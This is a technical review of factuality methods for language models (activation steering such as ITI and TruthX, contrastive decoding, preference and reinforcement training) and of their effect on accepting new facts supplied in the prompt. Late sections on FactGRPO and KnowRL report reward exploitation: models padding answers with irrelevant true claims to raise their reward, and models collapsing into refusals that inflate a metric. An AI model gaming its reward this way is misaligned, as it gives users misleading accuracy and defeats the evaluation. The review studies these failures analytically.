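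The pushes on the heads in each layer add up to one constant vector, which a developer can store in the model permanently with almost no extra computation. Because the vector is constant, the push is the same whether the prompt contains no document, a correct one or a false one.

ITI raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 43.5% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt raised LLaMA's score to 49.5%, and combining this with ITI raised it to 51.4%. A stronger intervention made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. Li, Patel and colleagues also tested the same directions on other question sets, without giving the model any documents. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and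 by 1.5 points on TriviaQA.

### TruthX: editing in a learned truthful space

ITI does not edit the feed-forward parts of each layer, where many researchers think a model stores much of its factual knowledge. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) edits the outputs of both the attention and the feed-forward parts. It is also designed to separate truthfulness from meaning, so that edits for truthfulness do not garble the sentence.

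The training data are triples of a question, a true answer and a false answer. For tokens that occur in both answers, TruthX records the model's internal signal x in each version. Two encoders then compress every signal into two shorter lists of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the signal from them:

h_truth = TruthEnc(x), h_sem = SemEnc(x)

x′ = Dec( h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth) )

Training combines three goals. First, the rebuilt signal x′ should match x. Second, signals from true answers should lie close together in the truthful space and far from signals from false answers, while the semantic space should group signals by meaning. Third, swapping the truthful parts of a matching true and false signal should make the decoder turn each into the other. After training, the editing direction δ is the average h_truth for true answers minus the average for false ones.

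While the model answers, TruthX encodes the current signal, works out how the decoded signal would differ between a shift towards truth and a shift away from it, and adds that difference:

Δ = Dec( h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth + δ) ) − Dec( h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth − δ) )

x_new = x + α Δ

It does this at the ten places in the network where true and false signals are easiest to tell apart. Unlike ITI's push, Δ depends on the current signal, and therefore on the prompt, but δ is still a single direction learned beforehand. *TruthFlow* (2025) instead computes a separate correction for each question.

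Zhang, Yu and Feng reported an average gain of 20% on TruthfulQA across 13 models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model rose from 34.6% to 54.2% on MC1, and from 31.9% to 65.5% on the combined score for written answers. Reversing the sign of the edit produced fluent nonsense, such as the claim that a person who picks up a penny would travel to a magical land of pennies and rainbows. The edit therefore controls something that separates true from false answers on this benchmark.

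It is less clear whether TruthX controls truthfulness in general, because it learns from one half of TruthfulQA and is tested on the other. On other datasets, it gained 4.7 points on Natural Questions, almost nothing on TriviaQA, and about 1 point or less on FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the one correct continuation of a passage out of four. The same paper reports a retest of ITI on Llama 2, in which ITI left the MC1 score unchanged and lowered scores on the three parts of FACTOR by 11 to 13 points.

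### What later tests of accuracy found

Bi and colleagues compared the methods on the Llama 2 chat models, in results they published in 2025. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the share of FActScore prompts that the model responded to:

| Model and method | MC1 | MC2 | FActScore | Responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unmodified | 37.6 | 54.6 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| 7B, DoLa | 32.9 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 40.7 |
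| 7B, ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 36.1 |
| 7B, ITI | 37.0 | 54.7 | 62.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, TruthX | 54.2 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 40.6 |
| 13B, unmodified | 37.7 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 77.0 |
| 13B, DoLa | 37.3 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 55.8 |
| 13B, CD | 28.2 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 74.2 |
| 13B, ICD | 45.6 | 67.5 | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| 13B, ITI | 38.9 | 53.4 | 55.3 | 78.9 |

Only ICD and TruthX improved all three accuracy scores, and their large gains were on TruthfulQA. On FActScore's biographies, no method gained more than 2.5 points with the smaller model. With the larger one, ICD gained 7 points, but the model responded to far fewer prompts. Multiplying the response rate, the number of facts per response and the share of facts supported gives about 12 supported facts per prompt with ICD, against 15 without it. CD lowered MC1 by more than 9 points. Bi and colleagues attribute CD's weak results to the similar factual knowledge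 of the 7B and 13B models it contrasts, which leaves little for the contrast to bring out.

Doubts about contrastive methods have since grown. *HICD* (2025) notes that simple subtraction can disrupt a model's original probabilities. It scatters the attention of selected heads to try to produce errors that are more useful to subtract. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding fails to stop image-describing models from mentioning objects that are not there.

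### What a truth direction may contain

ITI and TruthX both learn their directions from questions with no documents attached. In such data, when the model knows the true answer, that answer also matches its stored knowledge. Training on this data can't separate the two properties, so the learned direction may contain both, and steering the model towards true answers may also make it rely more on its stored knowledge.

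To see how this could affect updating, suppose that an internal signal has one component t for "this answer is true" and another, m, for "this answer matches what is stored". In the training data the true answers have both components and the false answers have neither, so subtracting the averages gives

δ = t + m

Suppose someone now supplies a correct document that contradicts the model's memory. The new answer has only the component t, and the old answer has only m. A push along δ supports both answers, but it supports the old one more if m is larger. A push along t alone would have helped the model adopt the new answer.

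TruthfulQA's questions could add to the problem, because many of their true answers reject a popular claim, as with the lucky penny. A direction learned from these answers might partly encode "contradict the popular claim", and a prompt asserting that the official language of the United States is German might then trigger the same objection.

This too is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is at most suggestive. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, note that methods for reading truth from internal signals often fail on new kinds of data, so they may have picked up accidental features of their training data. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* reports that the signals for factual accuracy and for faithfulness to the supplied text overlap inside models, and that correcting one often makes the other worse. The hypothesis predicts such an overlap, though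 it could have other causes. ITI's losses on FACTOR add little support. That test makes the model read a passage, but the passages do not contradict what the model has stored, and TruthX, which learned from the same benchmark as ITI, had no such losses.

Researchers could test whether the direction encodes only truth or also memory by applying the same push to two sets of prompts, one with true documents that correct the model's errors and one with false documents that contradict its correct answers. A direction that encodes only truth should make the model reject more of the false documents without rejecting more of the true ones. If it encodes memory, the model should reject more of both. MQuAKE-CF cannot separate these cases because its edits are invented, so even a perfect truth direction would lower a model's score on it. Researchers could also relearn the direction from examples in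 which the true answer comes from the document as often as from memory. The component m would then average out of δ, and if the hypothesis is right, the model should accept correct documents more often.

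## What accuracy methods did to the acceptance of new facts

The main evidence that accuracy methods make models more likely to keep old answers when given new facts comes from a paper that Bi and colleagues published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B below). Every accuracy method lowered the acceptance of new facts, at both model sizes and in every version of the test. But the size of the drop depends a good deal on the set-up, and its cause is less clear than they suggest.

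### How the test worked

The questions came from MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2, a smaller release of MQuAKE's invented edits that fixes contradictions in the original data. Bi and colleagues supplied the edits in two ways.

The simpler method, plain in-context editing, opens the prompt with 3, 5 or 10 worked examples. In one example, the question is about the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen, the edit is that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada, and the answer is "Ottawa". The test question follows, with only the edits relevant to it, so the model does not have to search for them. In one variant, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the answer that follows from the edits.

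The second way uses MeLLo, the system by Zhong and colleagues that keeps edits in a separate memory. On the question about Ivanka Trump's husband, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a smaller question, who the husband is, and a tentative answer from its own knowledge, Jared Kushner.
2. A retrieval program fetches the closest match from the memory of edits. Here it returns an irrelevant fact about David Cameron's wife.
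3. The model writes whether the retrieved fact contradicts the tentative answer. It does not, so the model keeps "Jared Kushner".
4. The model asks for Kushner's citizenship and tentatively answers "United States". This time the program returns the edit, which names Canada. The model notes the contradiction and adopts "Canada".
5. The model asks for the capital of Canada, disregards an irrelevant edit about the capital of the United States, and answers "Ottawa".

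Bi and colleagues consider MeLLo closer to realistic editing and think it can avoid errors in multi-hop reasoning by handling one hop at a time. But it is also harder for the model, which has to write each line in the expected form, adopt the relevant edit and reject the irrelevant ones. Even the unmodified models scored lower with MeLLo than with plain in-context editing.

### The results, recalculated

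The table below combines the results on accuracy and updating. The MC2 column gives the change in the TruthfulQA score in percentage points. The other columns give the percentage of edited questions answered correctly, with the percentage-point change from the unmodified model in brackets.

| Model and method | MC2 change | 3 examples | 10 examples, with reasoning | MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unmodified | | 68.5 | 82.5 | 54.5 |
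| 7B, DoLa | +6.2 | 52.3 (−16.2) | 62.5 (−20.0) | 39.4 (−15.1) |
| 7B, ICD | +14.5 | 50.1 (−18.4) | 60.5 (−22.0) | 29.8 (−24.7) |
| 7B, ITI | +0.1 | 51.9 (−16.6) | 65.7 (−16.8) | 31.5 (−23.0) |
| 7B, TruthX | +19.3 | 26.7 (−41.8) | 26.5 (−56.0) | 22.6 (−31.9) |
| 13B, unmodified | | 78.3 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
| 13B, DoLa | +6.2 | 58.3 (−20.0) | 70.3 (−16.0) | 35.6 (−28.2) |
| 13B, CD | −0.7 | 55.2 (−23.1) | 64.9 (−21.4) | 38.6 (−25.2) |
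| 13B, ICD | +11.9 | 59.5 (−18.8) | 67.6 (−18.7) | 39.5 (−24.3) |
| 13B, ITI | −2.2 | 64.3 (−14.0) | 65.7 (−20.6) | 34.5 (−29.3) |

TruthX raised the 7B model's MC2 score from 54.6% to 73.9%, the largest gain of any method, but cut its accuracy on edited questions from 82.5% to 26.5%. The other methods lowered accuracy on edited questions by 11.9 to 23.1 points, averaging 17.4, across all the settings for plain in-context editing, including those with 5 and 10 examples and no written reasoning.

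The declines Bi and colleagues print next to their scores are unreliable, because some are percentages of the original score and others are percentage points. One column of their table lists declines of 67.9 for TruthX and 20.0 for DoLa. The scores actually fell by 56.0 and 20.0 percentage points, or 67.9% and 24.2% of the original scores. The abstract gives the largest decline as 69.7%, which is probably 67.9% with two digits swapped. The introduction gives 60.3% for TruthX, which matches none of the method's four results.

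For ICD on the 13B model with MeLLo, the paper gives a fall of 52.2%, but a drop from 63.8% to 39.5% is a relative fall of 38.1%. This error affects the paper's conclusion that the larger model's score fell more with MeLLo. The conclusion holds for DoLa and ITI, but ICD lowered the larger model's score less than the smaller one's, which fell by 45.3%.

Every method except TruthX lowered scores by a larger percentage with MeLLo than with plain in-context editing. ICD cut the 7B model's score by 26.9% in in-context editing with three examples, but by about 45% with MeLLo, from 54.5% to 29.8%. Both tests put the new fact in the prompt, so a reluctance to accept new facts would not by itself explain the difference. Part of it may come from MeLLo's longer procedure, in which small losses in reliability at each step add up. If a question took nine steps and all of them had to go right, the two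 MeLLo scores would correspond to about 93% reliability per step without ICD and 87% with it.

### Was updating the price of accuracy?

If there were a trade-off, methods that raised accuracy more would also reduce updating more. On the 7B model, this pattern appears only because of TruthX. ITI, DoLa and ICD raised MC2 by 0.1, 6.2 and 14.5 points, but their updating losses with three examples were similar, at 16.6, 16.2 and 18.4 points. On the 13B model, CD slightly lowered MC2 and had the largest loss with three examples, while ICD had the largest gain in accuracy and a smaller loss.

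ITI and CD therefore made updating worse without improving accuracy on this measure. This does not show a tradeoff between accuracy and updating, because a method that only made the model worse at following a prompt would give the same result.

Bi and colleagues also compare the two effects by plotting the percentage change in MC2 against the percentage change in edited-question accuracy. They conclude that the methods reduce context-faithfulness more than they improve factuality. With three examples, TruthX raises MC2 by 35% and lowers edited-question accuracy by 61%. But these percentages depend on whether one counts successes or failures. If one counts failures, the probability that the model puts on false TruthfulQA answers falls by 43%, while its wrong answers to edited questions rise by 133%. The loss is then about three times the gain, instead of less than twice. Comparing percentage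 points is no better, because MC2 measures probability spread over listed answers, while the updating test counts answers the model writes.

The paper's appendix applies the updating test to four methods that use prompts or training. RECITE prompts the model to recite relevant passages from memory before answering. Conf-Num and Conf-Verb train the model to decline when it lacks the knowledge, and Self-Eval trains it on its own judgements of its answers. With ten examples and written reasoning, these methods scored 19 to 32 points below the unmodified 7B model and 29 to 39 points below the 13B model.

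These losses are larger than those of most of the contrastive methods, but Bi and colleagues give no TruthfulQA or FActScore results for these four methods, so the losses cannot be compared with any gain in accuracy. The methods may fail for different reasons. Reciting a passage puts the old fact into the text next to the new one, whereas a model trained to decline may refuse to answer a question with a strange premise, and a refusal counts as a failed update.

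### Probabilities of the old and new answers

To find out why updating got worse, Bi and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the answers to 2,000 questions from a related dataset, MQuAKE-Stubborn. They used an algorithm that finds tokens that appear in only one of the two competing answers. If the new answer is "United States" and the old one is "United Kingdom", the algorithm skips the shared word "United" and records the probabilities of "States" and "Kingdom".

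When the prompt contained the new fact, the new answer's token led the old answer's by an average of 33.6 points on the unmodified 7B model and 41.2 points on the unmodified 13B model. The accuracy methods other than TruthX reduced this lead to 7.7–23.9 points on the 7B model and 6.8–15.1 points on the 13B model. With TruthX, the old answer led by 7.6 points.

This is better evidence of a pull towards memory than the drop in scores, because a model that had only become worse at writing or reasoning would not be expected to favour the old answer. TruthX made the old answer more likely than the new one on average, and it also had by far the lowest score on edited questions.

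Probabilities and scores match less closely for the other methods. On the 7B model, the leads for DoLa, ICD and ITI range from 7.7 to 23.9 points, but their scores with three examples all fall between 50.1% and 52.3%. Bi and colleagues write that the lead correlates well with editing accuracy, but the correlation comes mainly from the unmodified model at one end and TruthX at the other.

For CD and DoLa, the mathematics of contrasting offers another explanation. Suppose that both sources give the new answer a probability of 0.6, the old answer 0.2 and an unrelated wrong answer 0.1. All three pass the plausibility condition with α at 0.1. Since the sources agree completely, every ratio is 1 and every log ratio is 0. The softmax then gives each of the three answers a probability of one third:

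| Answer | Both sources | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Old | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The contrast could lower the new answer's probability and raise the old one's, as in the measurements, without making the model rely more on its memory. It would do so by removing the information about which answer was likelier, leaving the model to choose at random among the plausible ones. Recording the probability of unrelated wrong answers as well would show whether this happened. A gain for the old answer alone would indicate a shift towards memory, while a gain for unrelated answers too would indicate that the contrast had flattened the probabilities.

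The same effect could change the answers themselves, because Bi and colleagues sampled every model's tokens at a temperature of 0.9 instead of always taking the most likely one. The original CD searched for the highest-scoring continuation. Sampling from a flattened distribution produces more unlikely tokens, and written reasoning gives it more chances to do so. With ten examples, writing out the reasoning raised the unmodified 7B model's score from 81.3% to 82.5% but lowered DoLa's from 66.5% to 62.5%. Bi and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning led the modified models to recall more stored facts. Both explanations fit these scores, but flattening does not apply to ITI or TruthX, so it cannot explain why they also lost accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning.

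### Hidden states before and after the new fact

ITI and TruthX act on a model's internal signals, so Bi and colleagues also compared hidden states for the new answer's tokens before and after they added the new fact to the prompt. They reduced each state from 4,096 numbers to two so that they could plot it. In the unmodified 7B model, the points spread out much more widely once the prompt contained the new fact. With ITI the change was smaller, and with TruthX the points stayed close to where they had been. Bi and colleagues conclude that both methods hold the hidden states near the model's stored knowledge and so keep new information from taking effect.

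The plots only weakly support this. The text says the hidden states were compressed with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve how widely a group spreads. But the axis labels are from principal component analysis, which does preserve spread along the directions it keeps. If the labels are right, the two axes cover only 32.4% of the variation in the hidden states.

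The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the algorithm takes the hidden states from the model's own output. If TruthX leads a model to write the old answer for some other reason, the states at those positions will resemble the earlier ones because the text is similar. ITI adds a constant shift to the states both before and after, so the distance between them doesn't change at the layer where the shift is added. Any narrowing must arise in later layers or from differences in what the model has already written.

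### Ignoring, denying and misformatting

Bi and colleagues sort the failures into three types and illustrate them with one question: what is the official language of the country where the *WWE Velocity* creator's spouse is a citizen? The edits make Stan Lee the creator of this wrestling programme and German the official language of the United States. The model should reason from Stan Lee to his wife, Joan Lee, then to her country of citizenship, the United States, and finally to German.

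- **Ignoring.** The model reasons from the real creator, Vince McMahon, to his wife Linda, the United States and English, as if the prompt contained no edits.
- **Denying.** The model accepts Stan Lee as the creator but objects that the official language is not German, and answers "English".
- **Misformatting.** The model drops the format of the worked examples. It writes that the language is German according to the context, then calls this incorrect and names McMahon and English.

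Both couples are American, so the first edit doesn't affect the final answer here, and only the edit about German determines whether an answer counts as correct. The misformatted reply contains the expected answer, marks it as dependent on the supplied text, and adds the model's own version of the facts.

Bi and colleagues do not report how often each type occurred, or how the unmodified models failed on the questions they got wrong. Most of the further examples in the appendix are of the ignoring type, which is what overconfidence in stored knowledge should produce. In one, the model still gives William Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet* when the edit replaces him with Gabriel García Márquez.

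Other examples fit less well. One question is on which continent the country of origin of the football club AS Monaco lies. The edits state that football comes from Italy and that Italy is in Oceania. The expected answer is evidently "Oceania", reached by going from the club to its sport and then to Italy. The model treated the question as being about the club and answered "Europe", reasoning that AS Monaco comes from Monaco, which contradicts neither edit. Several of the printed failures have the same form.

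In another case, the edit marries the singer Chad Kroeger to Maureen Lipman, an English actress. The model accepted the marriage but wrongly identified Lipman as Canadian, so it failed on the second hop, not on the edit. A third case concerns the official language of the country of the spouse of the author of *Nicholas Nickleby*. The model gave the author as Elizabeth Barrett Browning, although the novel is by Charles Dickens and no edit had changed that. It rejected the edit, which made the official language Hungarian, while making the kind of factual mistake that accuracy methods are supposed to prevent.

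### What the losses could mean

A modified model that answers "English" after ten worked examples has failed the task, because each example takes a false edit as given and answers accordingly. Its answer may still be true, since all the edits are invented, and TruthX's fall from 82.5% to 26.5% could on its face be an improvement for a user who might come across false documents. These results do not show that the same model would reject a credible report of a new prime minister. Bi and colleagues did not test true edits, or whether the modified models could still answer multi-hop questions without any edits.

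Because of the second omission, general damage remains possible. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper *One SPACE to Rule Them All*, provides some evidence of it. The paper tests how well models understand the relations between parts of a text, using passages from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated news articles. The overall score multiplies three components, so a low result on any one lowers the total. On the 7B Llama 2 chat model, TruthX raised MC2 from 51.3% to 70.5% but cut the discourse score from 17.4 to 5.8.

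Almost all of this apparent damage to reading came from one component of the score. Accuracy on counterfactual questions, which test robustness, fell from 27.1% to 9.6%, while the other two components fell by less than 4 points each. TruthX therefore did not make the model generally unable to read. DoLa and ITI had much smaller effects on this model, reducing the overall score to 15.9 and 14.8 respectively. On the newer Qwen2-7B, they reduced it from 26.5 to 15.0 and 17.3.

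Wang and colleagues combined their own results with the best published figures, so some of the differences may come from the set-up. Still, accuracy methods lowered scores on their test, even though it does not set supplied facts against stored ones. Whatever lowered those scores could also explain part of the loss on MQuAKE. With TruthX, the old answer rose above the new one, which still suggests a pull towards memory. For the other methods, the published results do not distinguish such a pull from poorer reasoning, misread questions or lost formatting.

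### Accuracy gains on newer models

Later studies have mostly retested accuracy rather than the acceptance of new facts, and much of the accuracy gain disappears on newer models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. Apart from the first LLaMA and Pythia, none showed a substantial gain on TruthfulQA. MC2 rose from 43% to 44% on the 7B Llama 2 and stayed at 49% on the 8B Llama 3. On the 72B Qwen 2, it fell from 63% to 46%, even with the best settings found.

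Part of DoLa's original gain came from a scoring error. Chuang and colleagues added up DoLa's raw contrast scores as if they were log probabilities, which can favour or penalise an answer for its length. When Da Silva and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities first, DoLa's gain in MC2 on the original 7B LLaMA shrank from 23 points to 11. Bi and colleagues followed the evaluation settings of earlier work, including Chuang and colleagues', so the 6-point gains they reported for DoLa may contain the same error.

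Da Silva and colleagues also found a likely reason for the weak results. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions stayed low through the early layers and then rose at the same layer. An early layer therefore has little information to tell them apart, so subtracting it helps little.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested three of the methods on the 8B Llama 3 Instruct model. Another language model judged whether each answer was both truthful and informative. Compared with always choosing the most likely token, the share of answers that were both was 1 point lower with DoLa and 2 points lower with CD and with ITI. These tests used only 100 or 200 questions, too few to rule out a modest gain or loss. CD raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93% but lowered the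 share of informative ones from 69% to 61%, much as it had on the older LLaMA models.

Other papers report similar results for ITI. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports that it raised the truthfulness of the 7B Llama 2 chat model only from 56.4% to 57.6%, and *REAL* (2025) reports lower TruthfulQA scores with ITI on two 7B Qwen2.5 models. *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025), however, found that DoLa still helped the 13B Llama 2 chat model on multiple-choice questions and produced truthful and informative written answers, although MC1 scores fell slightly on the 8B Llama 3.1.

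Neither Sun nor Da Silva and colleagues tested whether the newer models accept new facts. If DoLa, CD and ITI still impair updating in these models, where they no longer improve accuracy, developers would have little reason to use them. Written reasoning looks like a better option. Sun found that it raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 61% to 73% on 200 questions, although only one model judged these answers. In the tests by Bi and colleagues, it also slightly raised the unmodified models' accuracy on edited questions, by 1.2 points for the 7B model and 0.2 for the 13B model.

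## Training models to be factual, and its effect on the use of evidence

Developers can also make a model more factual by training it further, which changes its weights before anyone asks it a question. Typically the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker compares them with evidence, and training makes the model more likely to produce the more accurate ones. Some methods train the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Others use reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a numerical reward.

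### Learning from pairs of answers

Most pair-based methods build on direct preference optimization, or DPO. It takes a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and compares the model π with a frozen copy of its starting point, π_ref:

m = log [ π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ] − log [ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

loss = −log σ(β m)

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. The loss falls as the margin grows. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scaling factor. The formula has no term for truth, so if people prefer a confident answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra", DPO makes "Sydney" more likely.

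Training a model on answers more accurate than its own can make it less factual. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on biographies written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model's biographies had a FActScore of 39.1% without retrieved documents in the prompt and 55.4% with them. Training the model to imitate the document-based biographies lowered its score without documents to 35.7%. DPO that preferred the document-based biographies to the model's own lowered the score to 23.5%, while DPO on pairs of the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised it to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues think the document-based answers contain facts the model doesn't have, so imitating them teaches it to state things it cannot recall.

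FLAME, their full method, therefore keeps to the model's own knowledge:

1. The model classifies each instruction by whether it needs a factual answer.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate sample answers, it imitates its own earlier answers to the factual instructions and human answers to the rest.
3. It then writes several new answers to each factual instruction. A checker computes the share of each answer's claims that are correct according to retrieved text.
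4. The answers with the highest and lowest shares become a pair for DPO, unless they differ too much in helpfulness. Ordinary preference pairs go into the same training.

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, ordinary training in the same two stages gave a biography score of 42.3%, and FLAME gave 47.9%. Most of the gain came from fewer errors. With FLAME, the average biography had 28.5 wrong facts instead of 35.0, and 25.9 correct ones instead of 24.6.

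A method like this can select among facts the model already has but cannot add new ones. Suppose every answer from a model with 2024 data names Keir Starmer as the current prime minister. Training on pairs of those answers cannot teach the model that Andy Burnham now holds the office. If some answers instead leave out the name, an up-to-date checker will rank them higher, and the model will learn to omit it. A checker that relies on old articles will reward the answers that name Starmer.

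FLAME also needs a checker that can score every claim. F-DPO, by Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, uses a single label for each answer, h = 0 for factual and h = 1 for hallucinated. If the preferred answer in a pair is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then changes the margin to

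m_fact = m − λ Δh

where Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if the two labels are equal. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. In ordinary DPO, a pair has less and less influence on the model as its margin grows. If β were 0.1, a pair with a margin of 20 would have 12% of its maximum influence. After the subtraction it would still have more than 99.9%, so training keeps pushing the true and false answers apart.

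Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on seven models. It had the largest effect on Qwen3-8B, where the share of answers with noticeable factual errors fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The researchers describe the improvement over the starting models as consistent, but the error rate of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. On TruthfulQA, which has its own answer key, the MC1 score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

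A third method, FactAlign, trains on individually labeled answers instead of pairs. According to Amatya and colleagues, it labels an answer desirable if its factuality score is above the model's own average and undesirable otherwise, and it applies similar training to single sentences. It periodically samples new answers because the old ones stop resembling what the model would now write.

### Rewards for truth and for declining

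Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, applied reinforcement learning to models that write out their reasoning. The reward has three parts:

R = r_format + r_correct + r_fact

The format part is +1 if the output has the required structure and −1 otherwise. The correctness part is +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The last part, between 0 and 1, is the share of claims in the written reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

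The correctness part sets a threshold for guessing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Declining always scores 1, so answering has the higher expected score only if p is above two thirds.

KnowRL uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the model writes one right answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, the correctness rewards are 2, 1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0.25, so training reinforces both the right answer and the refusal. If the model never finds the right answer, training reinforces only the refusal.

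The results follow this logic closely. On 300 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL cut the wrong answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave about five right answers both before and after training. Users benefit from fewer false statements, but someone who reads only that errors fell by 20 points might assume that the model also gave more right answers.

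*FactGRPO*-style training, which *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) introduced, rewards long answers instead. If an answer makes T claims, of which S are supported, the reward is

r = S / (1 + T) + λ₁ log(1 + S) + λ₂ × judge

with −1 for a malformed answer. The first term is close to the share of supported claims. The second rewards detail, because a model could otherwise score well by writing very little, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) notes. In the third, another language model decides whether the answer is better than one from a reference model.

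This formula can reward padding. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 10/21, or 0.48, on the first term. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises this to 15/26, or 0.58, and also increases the second term, so only the judge can penalise them.

FAITH adds its estimate of what the model knows to the prompt, then gives a reward of +2, +1, −1 or −2 depending on that estimate. *FAITH* (2026) reports that word labels such as "known" work better than numerical uncertainty values.

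### An independent retest

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, and none reproduced in full:

- FLAME's gain in factuality held up, with a biography score of 54.2% against the published 47.9%. Its claim to cost nothing in helpfulness did not. Judges preferred its answers to those of the ordinary model in 37.7% of comparisons, instead of 51.2%.
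- FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points. A retrained version, which lacked some of the original general training data, ended 2.6 points below its baseline.
- KnowRL trained stably in one configuration, but collapsed into refusals with the released learning rate or without an initial supervised stage. The released model declined most SimpleQA questions, which raised its score because the metric leaves refusals out.
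- FactGRPO raised the share of supported claims slightly but lowered their number. This run had only a tenth of the published amount of training.
- FAITH's reinforcement learning gained 0.3 points on average, against a published 1.2.

They then used each of the five to train the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested the results on short questions and longer texts. The table gives percentages. The last two columns give precision, the share of claims in a biography that web search results support, before and after filtering out irrelevant claims.

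| Method | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA right | Biography precision | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
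| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

Amatya and colleagues found only two significant improvements over the untrained model, both on biographies and both after filtering. FAITH had higher precision, but its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims because its training had made its answers very short. FactGRPO gained 1.7 points on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. On SimpleQA, it was right slightly more often than the untrained model but gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

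The choice between pairs and reinforcement learning made little difference. Most of the methods' effects came from the initial supervised stage, and the later stage changed accuracy on the short questions by no more than 0.7 points. FactGRPO's later stage corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers and made 42 correct ones wrong.

The rewards also ranked the models differently. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's output with every method's reward, FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model it was used to train. They conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factual accuracy.

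The retest also has limits. It used one small model, trained adapters (small sets of added weights) instead of the whole network, gave some methods less training than they originally received, and ran each method once. It also left out F-DPO. FLAME raised factuality in its original setting, on a model almost nine times as large, so the null result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

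### What the factuality scores count

FActScore and VeriScore, the measure that Amatya and colleagues used for longer texts, count supported claims even if they are irrelevant. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual instructions, for every method that produced long responses. These drops are upper limits, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

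FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims, which Amatya and colleagues treat as a case of a model exploiting its reward. The evidence that training made the problem worse is mixed. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that produced long responses. Filtering out these claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4 points, compared with 7 for the untrained model. On the general instructions, however, filtering lowered its precision by 15 points, compared with 13 for the untrained model.

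Other scoring choices affect the results as much as the training does. A true claim counts as false if the search finds no support for it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Replacing the model that graded the TruthfulQA answers changed up to a third of the grades. Two of the researchers also audited 300 claims. Among the claims on which they agreed, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Such scores probably understate accuracy, and a difference of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

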